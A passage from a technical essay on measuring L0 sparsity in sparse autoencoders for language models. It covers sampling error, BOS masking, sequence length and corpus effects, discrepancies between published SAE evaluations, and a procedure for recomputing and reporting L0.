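*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* averages its results over 20 texts of 2,048 tokens, or 40,960 tokens. If $\sigma$ is 23, as in the thread, treating the tokens as independent gives a standard error of 0.11. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the correction multiplies this by about 14, to 1.6. The 40,960 tokens then give only as much precision as about 200 independent ones.

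Under these assumptions, the difference between two corpora has a standard error of about 2.3, so the Pile SAE's rise from 63 to 75 is about five standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance. With $\rho$ at 0.4, the rise would still be 2.6 standard errors. But with 20 texts per corpus, a difference of two or three latents could easily be due to chance.

Using longer texts barely reduces the standard error. Doubling their length to 4,096 tokens would leave it at 1.6, while doubling the number of texts would reduce it to 1.2. Sequences cut from one long document should also count as a single text, because they are still related. If the documents differ in length, resampling whole documents at random and recomputing L0 each time gives a suitable standard error.

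Two SAEs can be compared more precisely when they are evaluated on the same texts. A text that activates many latents in one SAE often does so in the other, so their errors partly cancel. To calculate the standard error of the comparison, the evaluator takes the difference in mean L0 on each text and applies $s/\sqrt{n}$ to those differences. This requires both SAEs' means for each text, so it is rarely possible with L0 values from separate papers.

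## What published evaluations chose and which comparisons hold

Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and SAEBench all exclude special tokens when computing L0, which removes the largest distortion. They still use different text and sequence lengths, and three other well-known sources give no token mask for their evaluations. Comparisons of SAEs scored by the same script usually hold, but a comparison between papers is convincing only if the gap in L0 is large.

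### The settings side by side

In this table, "not stated" means the description of the evaluation gives no value. The 128-token length for Bloom's SAEs comes from the discussion under the post.

| Source | Token mask | Sequence length | Corpus | Cut-off | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues, Gemma Scope | padding, start and end of sequence | 1,024 | text like Gemma 1's pretraining data | 0 | 2,048 sequences (2.1 million tokens) |
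| McDougall and colleagues, Gemma Scope 2 | padding, start and end of sequence | 1,024 | text like Gemma 3's pretraining data | 0 | 2,048 sequences (2.1 million tokens) |
| Karvonen and colleagues, SAEBench | BOS, EOS and PAD | 128 | OpenWebText | 0 | 32,000 sequences (4.1 million tokens) |
| Gao and colleagues | not stated | 64 | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| He and colleagues, Llama Scope | not stated | not stated (1,024 in training) | held-out SlimPajama | 0 | 50 million tokens |
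| Bloom, GPT-2 Small | not stated | not stated | not stated (OpenWebText in training) | not stated | not stated |

Gemma Scope and SAEBench use the same mask and cut-off, but their sequence lengths differ by a factor of eight and they use different text. SAEBench uses OpenWebText, which is public. He and colleagues list the Gemma Scope training data as proprietary, so nobody outside Google can repeat the Gemma Scope measurements exactly.

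Sampling error is small for both Gemma Scope and SAEBench. With the example values from the discussion of sampling error, a standard deviation of 23 and a within-text correlation of 0.1, the standard error of L0 is about 0.16 for Gemma Scope's sample and 0.04 for SAEBench's. If the two scripts gave L0 values several latents apart for the same SAE, the difference would have to come from text or length.

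Karvonen and colleagues define L0 as the average number of non-zero activations, which for SAE latents is the same as the average number above zero. The two counts differ for their principal component analysis (PCA) baseline, which rewrites each activation in terms of the main directions in which activations vary. PCA components can be negative, and nearly all are non-zero, so the baseline has an L0 close to the width of the model. Counting only values above zero would roughly halve it.

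A missing mask matters less for Gao and colleagues' results because they scale every input to length one, so a start marker can't inflate L0 through its norm. The marker's unusual direction could still affect L0 in their ReLU baselines. If each 64-token sequence opens with a marker, every 64 extra latents active on it add one to the average L0.

He and colleagues excluded the start and end markers from training, but give no mask for evaluation. They report that replacing ReLU with TopK cut L0 from around 150 to 50 while reconstruction stayed as good or improved. Counted start markers could have inflated the ReLU figure, but there is a ceiling. With $M$ latents and $T$ tokens per text, one marker per text can raise L0 by at most

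$$\frac{M - \bar N}{T},$$

where $\bar N$ is the mean count on the other tokens. Their smaller SAEs have 32,768 latents, so the ceiling is about 32 at 1,024 tokens. At least 118 of the 150 would then come from ordinary text. If the texts averaged only 500 tokens, at least 85 would. The claim survives either way for the smaller SAEs. For those with 131,072 latents the ceiling is about 128 at 1,024 tokens, which is too loose to settle anything.

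Naming the software library is not enough to identify a paper's evaluation settings. Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs with the dictionary_learning library on 1,024-token sequences from the Pile, but evaluated them on 128-token sequences from OpenWebText. Naming SAELens, which many people use to load released SAEs, is not enough either. The loading code on the Gemma Scope 2 model card specifies a release and an SAE, but no mask, text or sequence length. Defaults can also change between versions, so a paper that relies on a library's L0 function should give the version and the settings used.

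### Whether a label is a measurement or a target

The numbers in Gemma Scope file names, such as 68 or 71, are measured L0 values. Lieberum and colleagues varied the penalty weight to get SAEs of different sparsity, so they had no target L0 to put in the names.

Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall et al.) lists target L0s of 10 and 100 for the SAEs trained at every layer, and 10, 50 and 150 for a wider selection of SAEs at four layers of each model. The file names use "small", "medium" and "large" instead of these numbers. "Large" covers targets from 60 to 150, so two SAEs labelled "large" can have targets that differ by a factor of 2.5.

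McDougall and colleagues refer readers to a configuration file for the exact L0, but that value could be either the exact target or a measured mean, because the model card mentions the file right after listing the targets. The card also does not specify the text used for any L0. This matters because the SAEs are for a chat model, and L0 on chat models varies a good deal between ordinary text and the model's own responses. Anyone who needs a measured value for these SAEs should compute it.

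Karvonen and colleagues aimed for L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640, but warn that the SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty may miss these targets. Some evidently missed by a lot, since they report that L0 in the suite ranges from 20 to 1,000.

Llama Scope's SAE names don't include L0. A name such as L15R-8x-TopK gives the layer, the site, the ratio of latents to model width and the activation rule used in training. The activation rule can mislead, because He and colleagues converted the SAEs to a fixed threshold after training. A user who keeps the 50 largest values on each token, as "TopK" suggests, is running a different SAE from the released one.

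Bloom's SAEs come with a table instead of labels. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, the summary above the table gives an L0 of 5 for the first layer, less than half the 12.24 in the table. The 5 may be a misreading of the neighbouring L1 loss column, which has 4.58 in that row.

### SAEs scored by one script

When one team scores every SAE with the same script, they all share the same mask, text, length and cut-off. Karvonen and colleagues also train their own suite on identical data in identical order. With L0 below 100, they find a clear ranking on the sparsity-fidelity curve, with BatchTopK first, then TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs, and ReLU last. Between 100 and 500, most of the differences shrink. A shift in L0 that affected only some activation rules would distort comparisons most below 100, where researchers most often compare architectures.

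Comparing two SAEs evaluated with the same script isn't always a fair test of architecture. Karvonen and colleagues also scored Gemma Scope SAEs, but put the results in a separate appendix. They had trained their own SAEs on 500 million tokens of the Pile, while the Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens of other text. OpenWebText may resemble one of those training sets more than the other, and in the Qwen experiment an SAE's L0 was 19% to 25% higher on the corpus it had not been trained on.

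Averaging over a range of L0 can again mean comparing architectures at different sparsities. Karvonen and colleagues plot how scores change with dictionary size, averaging all results with an L0 between 40 and 200. A TopK SAE with $k = 40$ is exactly on the lower boundary. A JumpReLU SAE trained for an L0 of 40 that ends up at 38 is excluded, which shifts the JumpReLU average towards denser SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues say the plot is meant to show trends with dictionary size, not to compare architectures.

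Rankings can also change above a particular L0. Matryoshka SAEs, which arrange their latents in a hierarchy from general to specific, do best on five of the eight SAEBench metrics in the usual L0 range, but often lose that lead when L0 exceeds 200. If one script measures an SAE's L0 as 190, another could measure it as above 200.

A citation of SAEBench also needs to name the release. In the first version, from December 2024, ReLU SAEs had low levels of feature absorption, a fault in which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one fires in its place. After Karvonen and colleagues improved their ReLU training, those SAEs had the highest levels of all. They attribute the earlier result to a large share of latents that never fired. The reversal came from a change in the SAEs and isn't a measurement artefact, but a reader who mixed the two releases would compare an old ReLU SAE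 with newer SAEs of other types.

### TopK against JumpReLU when the average includes BOS

Evaluating SAEs with the same script can still bias the comparison against one activation rule. Suppose a TopK SAE and a JumpReLU SAE both average 70 active latents on ordinary tokens and reconstruct those tokens equally well. A correct plot would show them at the same point.

Now let the evaluator count BOS. The TopK SAE uses at most $k$ latents on any token, so its L0 stays at 70. The JumpReLU SAE has no such limit. If 7,017 of its latents are active on BOS, as in Wu's notebook, the dilution formula gives:

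| Average over | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens only | 70 | 70 |
| All tokens, 1,024 per sequence | 70 | 76.8 |
| All tokens, 128 per sequence | 70 | 124.3 |

The JumpReLU point moves to the right, where a reader expects better reconstruction. A formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their TopK SAEs on GPT-4 shows how much better. For $n$ latents in total and $k$ active ones, the normalised error is about

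$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \ln k \,-\, 0.017 \ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}.$$

With 16,384 latents, the error is 0.461 at $k = 70$ and 0.430 at $k = 124$. At 128 tokens per sequence, the JumpReLU SAE would therefore seem to have 7% more error than a TopK SAE with the same L0, even though the two are equally good. At 1,024 tokens per sequence, this false gap is about 1%.

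The formula describes another model, so the percentages are only a guide. By this formula, an L0 that is 78% too high makes the reconstruction look only 7% worse, because reconstruction improves slowly as latents are added. A 7% difference could still change which of two architectures appears better when their results are close.

If the JumpReLU SAE was trained on BOS, the bias can also have the opposite sign, but at 128 tokens it is at most about half a latent.

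Masking BOS fixes this bias, but TopK and JumpReLU SAEs still react differently when the text or its length changes. On unfamiliar text, a TopK SAE's L0 stays fixed and only its reconstruction can get worse, whereas a JumpReLU SAE's L0 and reconstruction can both change. Determining which SAE does better on the new text therefore requires measuring the whole curve of reconstruction against L0 again on that text.

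### Why both axes need the same mask

A point on a sparsity-fidelity curve is meant to show the error an SAE achieves with a given number of active latents. If the evaluator masks BOS when computing one of these values but not the other, the point doesn't give both values for the same set of tokens.

The vertical axis can move much further than the horizontal one. Scale the activations so that ordinary tokens have a mean squared length of 1, and suppose the SAE leaves an error of 0.2 on them, or 20%. Give BOS thirty times the usual length, so its squared length is 900, and put one BOS in every 128-token sequence. An SAE that never trained on BOS might leave half of that vector unexplained, an error of 450. The unexplained share over all tokens is then

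$$\frac{127 \times 0.2 + 450}{127 + 900} = 46\%.$$

An SAE that did train on BOS might leave only 0.1% of it unexplained, an error of 0.9, and the same calculation then gives 2.6% unexplained overall. Both SAEs leave 20% unexplained on ordinary text, but a plot that includes BOS in the vertical axis would show them at 46% and 2.6%. Masking BOS only in L0 would hide the reason for this gap, since the horizontal positions would look normal.

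Gao and colleagues avoid most of this by scaling each activation to unit norm before computing the error, so the BOS token counts no more than any other.

For the language model's prediction loss, masking BOS can mean leaving the loss at BOS out of the average, keeping the true activation there instead of the SAE's reconstruction, or both. Keeping the true activation affects predictions at every later token, because later tokens attend heavily to the first one. If a poor reconstruction replaces the BOS activation, predictions get worse throughout the text, and leaving BOS out of the average does not correct this.

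Lieberum and colleagues state that they mask special tokens "when aggregating the results", which specifies the first choice but not the second. Karvonen and colleagues mask these tokens in all evaluations but don't specify the second choice either. Two scripts whose masks are described identically could therefore give different losses for an SAE that never trained on BOS.

SAEBench also measures L0 on 32,000 sequences but the loss on only 3,200. The smaller sample is reasonable because both samples come from the same corpus and use the same sequence length and mask. However, the uncertainty in a plotted point is mostly in the loss, on the vertical axis.

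### One SAE scored by two scripts

The best test of whether L0 carries over between scripts would be a list of SAEs with an L0 value from each of two scripts. Gemma Scope almost provides one. Lieberum and colleagues measured its SAEs on 1,024-token sequences, and Karvonen and colleagues scored some of them again on 128-token sequences of OpenWebText. The rescored SAEs cover four dictionary sizes, from about 16,000 latents to one million, at three layers of each of two models.

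Karvonen and colleagues print the results only as plots, which are too coarse to compare a point with a label such as 71. They also run an online browser with results for hundreds of open-source SAEs, so anyone with access to the underlying values could probably assemble the pairs in an afternoon.

Since the mask and the cut-off are the same, any difference in L0 would have to come from sequence length and text. If L0 rises with token position, the shorter sequences give a lower L0. The change of text could raise or lower L0. Based on the Qwen evidence, a difference of 10% or 20% would not be surprising, but one of 100% would suggest a mistake, such as a missing mask or the wrong layer.

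The three cases already described are a weak substitute. Bloom's SAEs in a commenter's code and the SAE in Wu's notebook reproduced their reported L0 on the right model, but the Hugging Face user's SAE did not on a chat model. This evidence is encouraging but limited. Wu's average comes from 13 tokens with a standard deviation of 23, so its standard error is at least 6 and the agreement to within about one latent is partly luck.

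### Numbers from separate papers

L0 values can hardly be compared when the SAE, the model and the script all differ. An L0 of 50 from Llama Scope and one of 50 from Gemma Scope 2 come from models of different widths, trained on different text. The mix of frequently and rarely firing latents behind each value also differs. McDougall and colleagues report that an added penalty can remove every latent that fires on more than 10% of tokens. Because L0 is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, an SAE without such latents needs at least 500 latents to reach an L0 of 50, while one with a few very dense latents needs fewer.

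L0 is also hard to compare across layers of one model. In Bloom's table, it rises from 12.24 at layer 0 to 71.10 at layer 9, then falls to 53.79 and 59.16. Part of the rise comes from Bloom's use of the same L1 penalty weight at every layer, so L0 doesn't reliably show where the model represents the most. Bloom relays Georg Lang's objection that squared error grows with the square of the activations' norm, while the penalty grows only in proportion to the norm. The same weight therefore encourages sparsity less at later layers, where norms are larger.

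The vertical axes differ between papers as well. Lieberum and colleagues divide the squared error by the error of always guessing the mean activation. He and colleagues define explained variance as

$$1 - \frac{\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{x}\|^2},$$

which does not subtract the mean. If the mean activation accounts for half of the total squared length, an SAE with an error of 15% of that length explains 85% of the variance by He and colleagues' definition and 70% by the other. The second definition can never give the higher score.

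Prediction loss has a similar problem. SAEBench's "loss recovered" scores an SAE from 0, where the loss is as high as when zeros replace the activation, to 1, where it matches the original loss. Gao and colleagues point out that zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even poor SAEs score well. Their largest SAE for GPT-4 recovers 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with this SAE in place predicts text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

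As a rough rule, if two papers study the same model and layer, mask special tokens, and count values above zero, a gap in L0 of less than about a quarter could come from the text alone, and a twofold gap probably reflects the SAEs. If one paper reports no mask and uses short sequences, even a twofold gap is doubtful evidence of a difference between SAEs with thresholds. Across different models, a lower L0 isn't evidence of a better SAE. These limits come from a handful of measured cases, so a new experiment could change them.

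### The claim that one L0 is correct

Most uses of L0 only compare how sparse SAEs are, so the exact value hardly matters. It does matter in *Sparse but Wrong* (David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, ICML 2026), which argues that each SAE has a correct L0 for its training data and that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 below it.

Their reasoning starts from features that tend to occur together. If the SAE may use too few latents per token, it cannot give each feature its own latent, so it can lower its error by mixing correlated features into one latent, which then represents none of them cleanly. If it may use too many, it finds other solutions that also mix features. In their experiments on artificial data, where the true features are known, the SAE recovers those features when its L0 matches the true number of active features.

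The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the SAE itself. When latents mix features, their decoder columns point in more similar directions. They train SAEs with different L0 values and look for the one with the lowest average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder columns. On Gemma 2 2B, the best L0 by this measure is around 200. Sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can detect a labelled concept, also gives its best results near that L0.

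Other experiments broadly support this result. Gao and colleagues found that probe scores on GPT-2 Small first improve and then get worse as $k$ increases. In two of Karvonen and colleagues' tests of how well SAEs separate concepts, SAEs score best at an L0 above 400. They suggest this is because a low L0 forces several concepts into each active latent.

But Karvonen and colleagues conclude from the same benchmark that no L0 is best for all tasks, which is evidence against a single correct value. A lower L0 often makes latents easier for people to interpret, and they recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise. They also warn that sparse probing scores fall within a narrow range, and Gao and colleagues call their own version quite noisy, so a peak in such scores does not locate an optimum precisely. A defender of *Sparse but Wrong* could answer that a latent can be easy to describe and still be wrong,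 in which case interpretability scores would not show which L0 is correct.

The overlap between decoder columns depends only on the SAE's weights, so the same SAE has the least overlap whatever text or mask an evaluator uses. Its L0 of 200, however, can change with both. If it had 7,017 latents active on BOS, counting BOS in 128-token sequences would raise its L0 to 253. If a change of text shifted its L0 by the Qwen percentages, 200 could become anything from about 150 to 250.

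Errors of that size are too small to overturn the claim that common SAEs are too sparse on this model. The two Gemma Scope SAEs discussed above are labeled with L0 values of 68 and 71. The model card for Gemma Scope 2 recommends the "medium" band of 30 to 60 for most tasks, though that advice is for Gemma 3. A measurement setting would have to nearly triple L0 to raise 70 to 200, and none of the documented settings does that on the right model when BOS is excluded from the average.

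They do undermine any advice to pick an SAE with an L0 of 200. A user would need to measure L0 as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did, and the best L0 should also depend on the model, layer and dictionary size. To apply their result to another model, a user would do better to train a few SAEs and repeat the search than to copy the number.

### Whether to exclude special tokens or report them

Karvonen and colleagues mask special tokens because some SAEs, including Gemma Scope's, were never trained on them. It would be odd to judge an SAE mainly by an input its makers deliberately left out of training. Including BOS also makes L0 depend on the evaluator's choice of sequence length, because longer sequences dilute its effect on the average. And since the count on BOS never varies, averaging over it repeatedly adds no information.

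The argument against masking is that it hides a failure users will meet. Someone who runs a prompt through a model with a Gemma Scope SAE in place gets thousands of active latents on the first token, but the published L0 doesn't reflect this. McDougall and colleagues built Gemma Scope 2 partly for tracing how latents at different layers and tokens affect one another, and every prompt in that kind of work includes the first token.

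Reporting a headline L0 for ordinary tokens and a separate count for BOS addresses both concerns. For chat models, a third number can give the mean over the template's markers. Readers can then use the dilution formula to calculate the unmasked L0 at any sequence length, whereas they can't recover the separate values from a single average over all tokens.

### How to recompute an L0

The most reliable way to compare two published SAEs is to remeasure both with the same script. This takes little compute for SAEs on the same model and layer.

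1. Load the exact model that the SAE trained on, base or chat, and read activations from the right layer and site. Check whether the layer numbers start at zero.
2. Apply the input scaling that the SAE expects. The makers of Gemma Scope, SAEBench and Llama Scope built their scaling into the released weights, so users should pass in raw activations. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each vector's entries and scale the result to length one, and users of their SAEs must do the same.
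3. Use the activation rule of the finished SAE, such as the stored threshold for BatchTopK.
4. Take at least several hundred separate documents, put one BOS in front of each, and cut them all to the same length. Drop documents that are too short, so that padding never arises.
5. For every token, save the count of latents above zero, the squared error, the token's identity, its position and its document.
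6. Average the counts over ordinary tokens, and list the count on BOS and any other special tokens separately. Compute the error over the same ordinary tokens.
7. Average within each document first, and calculate the standard error from the document means.

A few checks catch most mistakes in measuring L0. A TopK SAE should have $k$ active latents on nearly every token, and the number active on the BOS token should be the same in every document. If L0 is close to zero or in the thousands on ordinary text, the input scaling or the layer is probably wrong. Reproducing the published setting as closely as possible first, then changing one setting at a time, makes it clear what caused each shift in L0.

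The table from step 5 is worth keeping because readers can use it to compute the average L0 for any other mask or shorter sequence length without running the model again. At four bytes per count, a sample the size of Gemma Scope's takes about 8 megabytes for each SAE, or around 17 gigabytes for all of the more than 2,000 SAEs in that release. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes of activations to train those SAEs, roughly a million times as much. Publishing the counts would let readers compute whichever average they need.

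### What to report beside an L0

A reader needs the following to interpret or repeat a measurement:

- the mean over ordinary tokens, with its standard error, and the rule that decides which tokens are ordinary
- the count on BOS, and on template markers for a chat model
- the number of texts, their length in tokens and the corpus
- the counting cut-off, and the activation rule or threshold in use during evaluation
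- the language model, layer and site
- the target L0 or $k$ from training, labelled as such

A caption can include all of this, as in this example with invented values: "L0 is 70.4 ± 0.2 on ordinary tokens (all except BOS) and 6,980 on BOS, measured over 2,000 OpenWebText documents cut to 512 tokens. A latent counts as active when its activation is above zero, and the JumpReLU thresholds are learned. Activations come from the residual stream after layer 20 of the Gemma 2 2B base model. The training target for L0 was 70."
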